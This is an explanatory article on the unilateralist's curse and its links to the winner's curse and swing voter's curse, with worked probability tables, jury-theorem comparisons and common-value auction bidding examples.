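# The winner's curse, the swing voter's curse and the logic of unilateral release

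## What is a unilateral release decision, and what links it to auctions and votes?

A unilateral release decision is a choice about whether to make something public when several people or groups can each do so without anyone else's consent. It is a subject in game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. The central result is that release happens too often even when everyone involved means well, because whoever judges release most favorably in effect makes the decision. Philosophers call this excess the unilateralist's curse. It is related to two older ideas, the winner's curse in economics and the swing voter's curse in political science. The winner's curse is the tendency of the winning bidder in certain auctions to have overestimated the prize. The swing voter's curse is the loss a poorly informed voter causes by voting, because that vote matters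 mostly when it overturns better-informed ones.

Suppose five laboratories have each discovered how a dangerous virus could spread more easily. Publishing the finding might help vaccine makers, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Each laboratory wants only what is best for the world, and each judges on its own whether publishing would do more good than harm. Four conclude that it would do more harm, but the fifth concludes the opposite and posts its paper, so the finding becomes public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a similar case, in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne variant of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference. Real disputes, such as those over mousepox and H5N1 influenza examined in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*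 (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), are more complicated.

### The parts of the model

Each of the five laboratories is a *holder*, a person or group able to release the finding without anyone else's consent. They act under the *unilateral release rule*, by which the finding becomes public if at least one holder releases it. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), it takes "just one well-meaning scientist" to release such a finding permanently. The rule matters most when nobody can undo the release, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder version of the problem remains when somebody can. Undoing a mistaken release costs money, and the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

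The value of release is the good it does minus the harm. The model treats this as a *common value*, meaning that it is the same for everyone and people differ only in their estimates of it. Many other things people compete for are worth different amounts to different people. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the dinner's worth to one bidder is unrelated to what the others would pay. If the five laboratories disagreed in this way, none of them would be mistaken, and the model would not apply.

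Common value is a demanding assumption because it requires the value of release to be the same whoever does the releasing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists win prizes for being first, so a laboratory that stands to gain from priority has a reason to publish that the other four do not share. Such self-interest can produce bad releases, but it is deliberately left out of the model to show that excess releases occur without it. The assumption is less demanding in another respect, since it does not commit the holders to a particular theory of what is good. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), allows the common good to include how wellbeing is distributed, and even things valuable apart from anyone's wellbeing.

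A holder's *estimate* is a private judgment of the value of release, equal to the true value plus an *error*. Suppose the true value is −1, on a scale where a typical error is about 1 in size, and five laboratories estimate it at −2.1, −1.4, −0.8, −0.3 and +0.4. Their errors are then −1.1, −0.4, +0.2, +0.7 and +1.4. The average of their estimates is −0.84, which is close to the true value. But a *naive holder* releases whenever their own estimate is positive, whatever the average, so if all five are naive, the laboratory at +0.4 publishes. The tilt towards release comes from this rule, since none of the laboratories is optimistic or careless by habit and their errors are as likely to be negative as positive.

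### Four tools

Most results in this field describe errors with the *normal distribution*, a bell-shaped curve on which small errors are common, large ones are rare, and overestimates are as frequent as underestimates. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. About 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. If the standard deviation is 1 and the true value is −1, a holder's estimate is positive only when the error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The normal curve is used partly for convenience. Ed Capen, one of the oil-company researchers who named the winner's curse, recalled in *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, that his group instead used a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very high values, which matched the shape they saw in actual bids.

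A *prior belief* is what a holder thinks before examining a particular case. If a holder estimates from experience that one in five findings of this kind would be good to publish, the prior probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a piece of evidence should move that belief. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if release is good than if it is bad. Bostrom and colleagues use a toy case in which each agent sees only a red or a green light, and green is right 75% of the time. Suppose green appears for 75% of good findings and for 25% of bad ones. A green light then has a likelihood ratio of 75/25, or 3, and a red light 25/75, or one third.

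Under *Bayes' rule*, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A holder who starts at 1 to 4 and sees green moves to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, and so should still think release somewhat more likely to be bad than good. If the two lights err independently and the holder then learns that a second laboratory saw red, the odds fall by a factor of three, back to 1 to 4.

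Estimates on a continuous scale work the same way. If the value of release can only be +1 or −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of zero has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the prior. The ratio is about 2.7 for an estimate of +0.5 and about 7.4 for an estimate of +1.

### One highest bid, k votes, one release

Auctions, committees and the unilateral release rule all turn a set of private estimates into one outcome. They are easiest to compare by whose estimate decides that outcome.

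In a common-value auction, the highest estimate decides the outcome. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes oil companies bidding for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, so firms with high estimates tend to outbid firms with low ones. This is still true if all the firms bid below their estimates by the same rule, because the order of the bids stays the same.

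Votes are more flexible because the number of approvals required can vary. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. The members share the same objectives and differ only in judgment, which is the common-value assumption. If members approve whenever their estimate is positive, the *k*-th highest estimate determines the outcome, because at least *k* members approve only when that estimate is above zero. A majority vote among the five laboratories sets *k* at 3, so the finding stays secret because the third-highest estimate is −0.8.

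Unilateral release sets *k* at 1. The highest estimate decides, as in the auction, and here it is +0.4, which is enough for release. Letting any one holder publish is the same as requiring all five to agree to withhold. A jury that must be unanimous to convict has the same form, because one juror can prevent a conviction just as one holder can end secrecy.

How much *k* matters is easy to see with the red and green lights. Suppose each of the five laboratories sees its own light, the lights err independently, and each laboratory favours release when its light is green. Sah and Stiglitz's formula then gives these chances of release:

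| Rule | Whose estimate decides | Chance of release if release is good | Chance of release if release is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may release (*k* = 1) | The most optimistic | 99.9% | 76% |
| Majority (*k* = 3) | The middle one | 90% | 10% |
| All must agree to release (*k* = 5) | The most pessimistic | 24% | 0.1% |

With a low *k*, almost every good release goes ahead, but so do most of the bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common bad findings are and how much harm they do. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that, with two decision makers, the choice of rule depends on the cases where they split. If projects with one vote for and one against are worth accepting on average, either person should be free to accept; if not, both should have to agree. With the lights above, a split carries no information because one green and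 one red cancel out, so the choice depends on the prior and the stakes. At a prior of 20%, with as much to lose from a bad release as to gain from a good one, both should have to agree.

The table makes the large simplifying assumption that people judge in the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure will generally affect when its members approve. A holder who knows that a single release is enough can respond by raising their *cutoff*, the lowest estimate at which they release.

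The case for doing so starts from the idea of being *decisive* ("pivotal" in the voting literature), which means that one's own choice changes the outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, point out that a bid matters only when it is the highest and a vote only when it swings the election. A holder's choice to release matters only when all the others withhold. So in each setting, supposing that one's choice matters means supposing something about what the others have concluded, and their conclusions are evidence about the common value. Judging an act on that supposition is called *conditioning on being decisive*.

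The three settings differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A bidder wants a bargain for their own firm, and that firm loses money if it overpays for a lease. A holder in the release model is trying to act in everyone's interest, and a wrong estimate harms everyone.

### When any one party can block

Some arrangements let each party block an action rather than start it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agrees to free the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Treaties that need every signatory to ratify them work this way, and so does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

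Here the most pessimistic estimate decides, so the error is the opposite one, and good initiatives fail too often. Replacing every estimate with its negative, and "release" with "block", turns each result about release into a result about blocking. The bottom row of the table shows this. When all five must agree, a good release goes ahead only 24% of the time, so somebody blocks it 76% of the time. Somebody also releases a bad one 76% of the time when any of the five may release.

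The Security Council fits the model only in part. Some vetoes reflect national interest, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, and in those cases the parties have no common value to estimate. Other vetoes may come from disagreement about what serves the common good. When the United States vetoed a draft resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, for example, it said the resolution would hinder peace talks.

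### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the theory comes from the oil business. According to AAPG Explorer, Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s, then was short of money for a couple of years. Three of its researchers, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, worked out how far below its own estimate a company ought to bid. Capen presented the idea at an engineers' meeting in 1970, where he had an audience of 600 guess his weight to show how widely estimates vary, and the three introduced the term "winner's curse" in a 1971 paper. Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied the reasoning to elections in a 1996 paper, using the oil lease as their model case, and to unanimous juries in *Convicting the Innocent* in 1998. The version about well-meaning people who can each act alone came from Oxford's Future of Humanity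 Institute. Stuart Armstrong wrote a technical report there in 2012 on identical agents facing the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues followed with a working paper in 2013 and a journal version in 2016. The 2013 paper presents the curse as a moral analogue of the winner's curse and cites Thaler for it. It cites neither Feddersen and Pesendorfer nor Sah and Stiglitz, who almost thirty years earlier had analysed the rule that any one member may accept.

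## Why does the most optimistic holder act, and how does the risk grow with the number of holders?

When holders are naive, a bad finding stays secret only if every one of them judges it bad. Bostrom and colleagues give a short formula for the probability of release, based on the true value of release, the number of holders, and the spread of their errors. Even a handful of careful, well-meaning holders can make a bad release more likely than not.

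### The formula

Let *V* be the true value of release and *N* the number of holders. The holders' errors are independent of one another, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a holder's error is at most *x*.

A naive holder withholds when the estimate is zero or less, which happens when the error is at most −*V*. This has probability *F*(−*V*). If *V* is −1 and errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the holder withholds with probability *F*(1), or 84.1%, and releases with probability 15.9%.

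Because the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* holders withhold is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case somebody releases, so:

Chance of release = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If five laboratories hold a finding worth −1 and each has an 84.1% chance of correctly withholding it, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 42%. At least one releases it the other 58% of the time.

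Sah and Stiglitz had already used the same expression. They noted in their 1985 paper that as the number of units grows, the probability of accepting any project, good or bad, approaches one. Their projects come in only two types, each with a fixed chance of approval. Bostrom and colleagues let the value vary continuously, so their version also gives the risk for findings that are slightly bad, clearly bad or disastrous.

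| Number of holders | Chance of release if *V* = −1 | If *V* = −2 | If *V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

By Bostrom and colleagues' formula, the probability for a value of −1 is 49.9% with four agents and passes 50% with five, not "for just four agents" as they write. The error is tiny and does not affect their argument.

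Each additional holder matters only when all the others withhold. The fifth holder adds about 8 percentage points in the first column, and the twentieth adds only 0.6 because one of the other nineteen has nearly always released the finding already.

### Clearly bad findings need many more holders

It takes five holders to make release more likely than not when the value is −1, 31 when it is −2, and 514 when it is −3. The number rises so quickly because large errors are much rarer than moderate ones on the normal curve. A single holder's chance of releasing falls by a factor of 7 between −1 and −2, then by a factor of 17 between −2 and −3. When the chances are small, the group's risk is roughly the single holder's risk times the number of holders, so the number needed rises by similar factors.

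These values are measured in units of the typical error. A finding worth −1 is below zero by one typical error, which makes it a fairly close call. If all five laboratories halved their errors, the same finding would be equivalent to one worth −2, and its chance of release would drop from 58% to 11%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. If the nations differ only in their judgment, this split is most likely when each has a one-in-twenty chance of thinking the project good. If their errors have a standard deviation of 1, that chance corresponds to a true value of about −1.6 for the project. Even at that value, at least one of the twenty would act 64% of the time.

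The figures for very bad findings depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, which produces more extreme values, 97 holders rather than 514 are enough to make the release of a finding worth −3 more likely than not. Bostrom and colleagues chose normal errors to illustrate the model and had no data on how people misjudge hazards, so the right-hand column is less reassuring than it seems.

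### What the loss looks like

Slightly bad findings are very likely to be released but do little harm. In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the expected result for naive holders as the value of release multiplied by the chance that it happens. With five holders, the expected result is about −0.1 for a finding worth −0.1, which is almost always released, −0.58 for one worth −1, and −0.02 for one worth −3, which is almost never released. The greatest expected loss comes from moderately bad findings, worth around −1. Adding holders raises the total expected loss and shifts it towards worse findings. With twenty holders, the greatest expected loss is twice as large and comes from findings worth about −1.4.

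Extra holders make it less likely that everyone wrongly withholds a good finding, but this benefit shrinks quickly. One holder releases a finding worth +1 about 84% of the time, two holders 97.5%, and five practically always. Going from five holders to twenty barely raises the release rate for good findings, but it raises the rate for findings worth −1 from 58% to 97%.

Even two or three holders may be too many. In the example of the red and green lights, each light is right 75% of the time and a holder releases on green. Adding a second holder raises the chance of release by 19 percentage points whether the finding is good or bad. Adding a third raises it by 5 points for good findings and 14 points for bad ones. So if good and bad findings are equally common and the stakes are equal, the second holder makes no difference on balance and the third does harm. Sah and Stiglitz proved a more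 general result in 1988 for an organisation where any one unit can approve a project. The best number of units is larger when the mix of projects is better, and smaller when evaluating them costs more.

### How large is the highest error?

In the table, release happens whenever the highest error is greater than −*V*, because the most optimistic estimate is the true value plus the highest error. Each holder's error is zero on average, but the highest of several errors averages above zero because it is always the largest one.

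Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, computes the average size of the largest error when errors are normally distributed. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two holders, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, finds that the gap between the highest and lowest of a hundred draws averages 5.015 standard deviations. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the average maximum is half that gap, again about 2.51.

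All of these figures grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors. For five holders and a standard deviation of 2, the highest error averages about 2.3.

The average highest error is a slightly misleading guide to whether anyone releases. With four holders it is 1.03, so the highest estimate of a finding worth −1 is just above zero on average. But occasional very high errors pull that average up, and the highest estimate is below zero slightly more than half the time, which is why the table shows 49.9% for four holders.

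The highest error grows more slowly as the group gets larger. Going from one holder to two adds 0.56, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. About one error in 6 is above +1, one in 44 above +2, one in 740 above +3 and one in 32,000 above +4, so each further step up requires multiplying the size of the group by a larger factor. Gwern gives a simple ceiling on the average highest error, the square root of 2 ln *n*, where *n* is the number of draws and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling that ceiling requires raising the number of draws to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. The ceiling is far too high for small groups (2.1 for ten holders, against the true 1.54), but it makes the slowdown easy to see.

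Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that fits closely from two draws up to a hundred million:

Expected highest error ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4

A logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly once *n* is large. Even with ten billion holders, more than the number of people alive, the expected highest error would be only about 6.4.

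The chance of release still tends to 1, even though the highest error grows slowly, because that error only has to exceed −*V*, which does not change with the number of holders. The normal curve has no upper limit, so the highest error in a large enough group will almost certainly pass any fixed point. The highest error also becomes more predictable as the group grows. Its standard deviation is about 0.67 for five holders and 0.43 for a hundred. With a hundred holders, the highest error is nearly always near 2.5, so a finding worth −1 has practically no chance of staying secret.

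Bostrom and colleagues prove the limit in two lines. If a holder has any chance of releasing, the probability that they don't, *F*(−*V*), is less than 1, so it shrinks towards zero when multiplied by itself repeatedly. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the finding's harm exceeds it. If errors are spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73, which again gives a standard deviation of 1, no holder will ever release a finding worth −2, however many there are. But at least one of five holders will release a finding worth −1 about 69% of the time, which is more often than with normal errors.

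### Ordinary people on an unlucky draw

Because every holder's error comes from the same distribution, the holder who releases one bad finding will probably not be the one who releases the next.

Holders who mistakenly release a harmful finding usually expect only a modest benefit. A holder releases a finding worth −1 only if their error is above +1. The average error among such holders is 1.5, so on average they believe release is worth about +0.5. For a finding worth −3, the average belief is even lower, about +0.3, because most errors big enough to cause a release are only just big enough. Holders therefore can't tell from their own estimates that release would be disastrous.

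Bostrom and colleagues give a similar historical example. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The example fits imperfectly, since Austin also wanted to hunt them for his own pleasure.

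The model leaves out selfishness. Bostrom and colleagues note that selfishness can lead to bad decisions, either because what is good for the holder is bad for everyone else or because the holder overestimates their own gain.

Optimism bias raises the risk of release further. Suppose every holder tends to overrate findings by half a unit. A finding worth −1 then looks on average like one worth −0.5, so a single holder releases it 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time. Much of the increase due to bias would occur even with only one holder, so Bostrom and colleagues treat optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse.

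If holders tend to be pessimistic, it takes more of them to make a harmful release likely, but the risk remains as long as large enough errors are possible. If every holder instead *underrates* findings by half a unit, a single holder releases a finding worth −1 only 7% of the time. The chance that at least one holder releases it rises to 29% with five holders and to more than half with eleven.

Having more holders can sometimes usefully offset such pessimism. A single holder with this bias releases a mildly good finding, worth +0.25, only 40% of the time, while a group of five such holders releases it 92% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suspect it is rare. If it is common in some field, giving more people the power to release could improve decisions there.

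### Why a jury gets better as it grows

The results so far look like the reverse of a much older one, now called the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1.

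If each member is right 84% of the time, then close to 84% of a very large group will be right, and the chance that fewer than half are right is negligible.

The holders in the release model meet these conditions. When a finding is worth −1, each holder independently has an 84% chance of being right. If three holders decide by majority vote, they release the finding 6.8% of the time, compared with 40% if any one of them may release it. With five holders the figures are 3.1% and 58%, and with eleven they are 0.4% and 85%. The holders and their estimates are the same under both rules, but adding holders makes this harmful release less likely under majority rule and more likely when any one of them can act.

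Under majority rule, the middle estimate decides the outcome, and it settles close to the true value as the group grows because high and low errors balance out. When any holder can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which has none above it to balance it and moves further from the true value as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's theorem as a statement about the group's average estimate. Strictly, the theorem is about votes, which don't reflect how strongly anyone feels, so it tracks the middle estimate, but the contrast they draw between majority rule and acting alone holds either way.

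The unilateral rule can fail often even when every holder is highly competent. Suppose 69 holders each independently recognize a bad finding 99% of the time. A majority of them will essentially never be wrong, but there is a 50% chance that at least one will release the finding.

Both results depend on independent errors, which is the weakest part of Condorcet's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who do not influence each other can still err together, because they usually share evidence, concepts and methods, and misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. The entry therefore rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible. Majority voting can still do well under weaker conditions, since Bostrom and colleagues cite work showing that members need to be right more than half the time only on average, and that some correlation between their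 votes does no harm. In the release model, shared errors partly help, because holders who err together give the group fewer separate chances to produce a very high estimate.

### When some holders judge worse than others

So far we have assumed that every holder is equally accurate. Real laboratories differ in how well they can judge a hazard, and these differences matter a great deal under the unilateral release rule.

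*The Efficiency of Mediocrity* (Kretschmer and Jaspersen, 2020) models organisations in which an evaluator approves a project when a noisy signal of its value exceeds a threshold. The chance of approval depends on the true value, the threshold and the standard deviation of the evaluator's error. A naive holder's threshold is zero, so the chance that the holder acts depends on the true value divided by the standard deviation of that holder's error.

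If a finding is worth −1, a holder whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 releases it 31% of the time, because its value is only half a standard deviation below zero. A holder whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 releases it 2.3% of the time, because for them its value is two standard deviations below zero. Both underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it, so the less accurate holder is no more inclined to optimism. But an underestimate doesn't change a holder's decision, since withholding is already the right choice, while a large overestimate leads them to release the finding.

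When holders are unequal, the chance that everyone withholds is the product of their separate chances of withholding. Suppose four laboratories have errors of 0.5 and a fifth has errors of 2. Without the fifth, the group would release a finding worth −1 in 8.8% of cases. Adding the fifth raises this to 37%. When the finding is released, the fifth laboratory is among those releasing it 84% of the time and is the only one 76% of the time.

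The gap widens as findings get worse. At a value of −3, a holder with errors of 2 still releases 6.7% of the time, against 0.13% for a holder with errors of 1. One such holder is as dangerous as about fifty of the more accurate kind. If a field contains even a few people who judge hazards badly, nearly all the risk of a disastrous release comes from them. Their contribution on the good side is small, because accurate holders would release most good findings anyway. (A holder who knew that their own errors were large could compensate by demanding a higher estimate before releasing, but a naive holder does not.)

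Raising the average level of skill can therefore be a poor way to reduce the risk. In the group of five, giving the four accurate laboratories perfect judgment would lower the chance of a bad release only from 37% to 31%. Halving the fifth laboratory's errors would lower it to 23%, and preventing that laboratory from releasing on its own would lower it to 8.8%.

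## What is the winner's curse, and how do rational bidders avoid it?

A naive bidder in a common-value auction, like a naive holder, takes their own estimate at face value and so suffers the winner's curse. A rational bidder also wins mostly when their estimate is too high, but avoids the loss by working out in advance what winning would imply about the prize's value and bidding less.

### Oil leases and the first models

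Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote their 1971 paper to explain why oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. According to Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001), they argued that companies based bids on their own estimates and ignored what winning implied about those estimates. A company usually lost the tracts it underestimated, so its errors did not balance out among the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) formalized this argument and showed that it holds under much more general conditions.

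The engineers also studied a sale of drilling rights in Alaska, near one of the largest oil deposits on Earth. The winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*. The winners could have bid a third less and still taken four out of five of the leases. That doesn't prove that they lost money, because the leases could have been worth more than the highest bids. Many economists doubted that experienced firms would keep overbidding. Kagel and Levin mention that companies may have talked about a curse to persuade their rivals to bid less.

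Robert Wilson, an economist at Stanford, was already studying what a rational bidder should do. In 1967 he analysed an auction in which one bidder knows exactly what the prize is worth and the other has only a rough estimate. The less informed bidder has to randomize, because if their bids were predictable, the informed bidder could bid slightly more whenever the prize was worth it and let them win only when they had bid too much.

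In Wilson's 1969 paper, each bidder has a private estimate of the same unknown value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) credits the paper with the first equilibrium analysis of bidding under common values. In an equilibrium, no bidder can do better by changing only their own strategy. If there are two bidders and the one with the higher estimate always wins, winning implies that the rival's estimate was lower. That estimate is also evidence of the prize's value, so the prize is worth less on average than the winner's own estimate suggested.

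### Why private values bring no curse

This reasoning works only if a rival's estimate is evidence about what the prize is worth to the bidder. It isn't in a private-value auction, such as one for dinner with a celebrity.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder with a private value should bid that value, whatever the others do. Bidding lower risks missing a bargain, and bidding higher risks paying more than the prize is worth.

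In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid, so even a bidder with a private value bids below it to leave some profit. Economists call this *shading* a bid. In a common-value auction, bidders shade both to leave a profit and to correct for the winner's curse, and the number of bidders affects these two adjustments differently.

Most real auctions fall between pure private value and pure common value. A buyer may enjoy a painting and also hope to resell it, and several bidders may each know something about whether it is authentic. Oil leases are close to the common-value extreme.

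### Subtracting the curse from a bid

Kagel and Levin give an example that can be solved by hand. Suppose each company's estimate of a lease's value is equally likely to fall anywhere within $12 million of the true value, and the companies' errors are independent. Before making an estimate, each company considers every value over a wide range equally likely (a flat prior).

One company estimates the lease at $100 million. The true value could then be anything from 88 to 112 (all figures are in millions of dollars), and it averages 100. The company has three rivals, and its estimate is the highest only if all three of theirs are below 100. How likely that is depends on the true value:

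| True value | Chance that one rival's estimate is below 100 | Chance that all three are |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 100% | 100% |
| 94 | 75% | 42% |
| 100 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 106 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 112 | 0% | 0% |

If the lease is worth 88, nobody can estimate it at more than 100, so the company's estimate of 100 is certain to be the highest. If it is worth 106, all three rivals would also have to estimate it below 100, which rarely happens. Having the highest estimate therefore makes the low values much more likely than the high ones. The average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is, is 92.8.

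There is a shortcut to the same answer. The estimates fall at random along a line 24 long, centred on the true value. On average, *n* random points divide a line into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest estimate lies 24/(*n* + 1) below the top end. Since the top end is 12 above the true value:

Average excess of the highest estimate = 12 − 24/(*n* + 1) = 12(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

This comes to 7.2 with four bidders and 9 with seven. With four bidders, the highest estimate is too low only one time in 16.

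If all four companies bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner loses 7.2 on average. If each subtracts 7.2 from its estimate, a company with an estimate of 100 bids 92.8 and breaks even on average when it wins. Bostrom and colleagues describe a rational bid as the expected value of the prize given that one wins. In a first-price auction, that value is only an upper limit. A company that expects to break even loses nothing by bidding lower, and it makes a profit on average if it still wins.

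In equilibrium, each company subtracts almost exactly 12 from its estimate. (Kagel and Levin's formula has a further term, which matters only for leases near the bottom of the range of possible values.) The company with an estimate of 100 therefore bids 88. Of the 12 it subtracts, 7.2 corrects for the winner's curse and 4.8 is profit margin. This bid can't lose money, because the lease is worth at least 88.

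Competition doesn't push the bid above 88. Suppose the company raises its bid by 1 while its rivals keep subtracting 12. It pays 1 more in the one auction in four that it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.25 per auction on average. It also wins an extra one auction in 24, in which the best rival's estimate is just above its own. The lease is worth 94 on average in those cases, so the company makes about 6 each time, or 0.25 per auction on average. This gain offsets the cost, so the company has no reason to change its bid.

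### Bidding as if tied with the best rival

The figure of 94 in that calculation is also the company's rational bid in a second-price auction. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, proved the general rule. Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be the expected value of the prize to a bidder whose own estimate is *x* when the highest rival estimate is *y*. In equilibrium, the bidder bids:

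*b*(*x*) = *v*(*x*, *x*)

In a second-price auction, bidders work out what the prize would be worth if their own estimate tied with the highest rival estimate, and they bid that amount. The tie matters because a bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, not what they pay. Raising it slightly changes the result only when the best rival's bid is just above it. If everyone bids by the same rule, the two bidders' estimates are almost equal in that case.

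Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to “Level-k Auctions”*, work out the bidding rule for evenly spread errors. When errors can be as large as 12, each company bids its estimate minus 12, plus 24/*n*, where *n* is the number of bidders. With four bidders, a company with an estimate of 100 bids 94.

Suppose the best rival's estimate is 96, so the rival bids 90. The company wins and pays 90 for a lease worth 93 on average, given the two estimates. If the best rival's estimate is instead 112, the rival bids 106 and the company loses. Winning would have been worse, because the company would have paid 106 for a lease worth about 104.7 on average. Milgrom and Weber's proof generalizes this comparison. When the company's estimate is *x* and the best rival's is *y*, winning means paying *v*(*y*, *y*) for something worth *v*(*x*, *y*) on average. That is profitable exactly when *x* is greater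 than *y*, which is also exactly when a bid of *v*(*x*, *x*) wins.

The same rule covers private values, where a rival's estimate doesn't affect what the prize is worth to the bidder. In that case *v*(*x*, *x*) is just *x*, and the rule becomes Vickrey's advice to bid one's own value.

Bidders need a smaller correction when they can see some of what their rivals know. In an *English auction*, the price rises openly until one bidder remains, so bidders can learn something about their rivals' estimates from when those rivals drop out. Milgrom and Weber showed that the expected price is therefore at least as high in an English auction as in a second-price auction, and at least as high in a second-price auction as in a first-price one. In the example with four companies, the average price is 4.8 below the true value in a first-price auction, 3.6 below in a second-price auction and 2.4 below in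 an English auction. Sellers can also raise the expected price by committing to publish every expert appraisal, good or bad. Publishing only the good ones works less well, because rational bidders treat silence as a bad sign.

A bidder can profit from private information even if it is poor. Milgrom and Weber describe a first-price auction in which two bidders have the same good estimate and a third has a less accurate estimate that only they have. In equilibrium, the two well-informed bidders make no profit because they compete away each other's advantage, but the third may make one.

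### Why more bidders can mean lower bids

In a private-value auction, extra competition pushes bids up. If private values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction is half the bidder's value with two bidders, three quarters with four and six sevenths with seven. With common values, a second effect pushes bids down. The highest of seven estimates tends to exceed the true value by more than the highest of four, so bidders have to make a larger correction.

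For a company with an estimate of 100 in the oil-lease example, the figures are:

| Number of bidders | Average value of the lease if this estimate is the highest | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 100 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 88 | 94 |
| 7 | 91 | 88 | 91.4 |
| 20 | 89.1 | 88 | 89.2 |

In the first-price auction, the two effects happen to cancel. Going from four bidders to seven increases the correction from 7.2 to 9 and cuts the profit margin from 4.8 to 3, so the bid stays at 88. With other patterns of error, either effect can be larger.

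In the second-price auction, a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price they pay, so they have no reason to lower it to protect a profit margin. They lower it only to correct for the winner's curse, and the bid falls steadily as rivals join. With two bidders, no correction is needed. If both estimates are 100, they are as likely to be too low as too high. With four bidders, a tie for the highest estimate means that the other two estimates are lower, so the tied estimates are probably too high.

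Lower bids don't always mean a lower price, because a larger group usually has a higher top estimate. In this example, that is enough to make up for the extra caution. In the first-price auction, the average price rises from 4.8 below the true value with four bidders to 3 below with seven. In the second-price auction, it stays at 4 below when the number of bidders rises from two to three. The extra caution can also have the larger effect. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, estimated that for many New Jersey state contracts, where the lowest bid wins, the median cost to the state rose with the number of bidders.

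Rational bidders would behave this way, but bidders in laboratory auctions have not always done so. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, reports that people who had learned to make a profit in groups of three or four lost money again in groups of six or seven. Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game*, found that bidders still relied on simple expected values.

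### When the price approaches the true value

In the oil-lease example, the average price in a first-price auction with *n* bidders is 24/(*n* + 1) below the true value, so the gap shrinks towards zero as bidders join. With a hundred bidders it is only about 0.24, so the price is far more accurate than the companies' individual estimates, which can be off by as much as 12.

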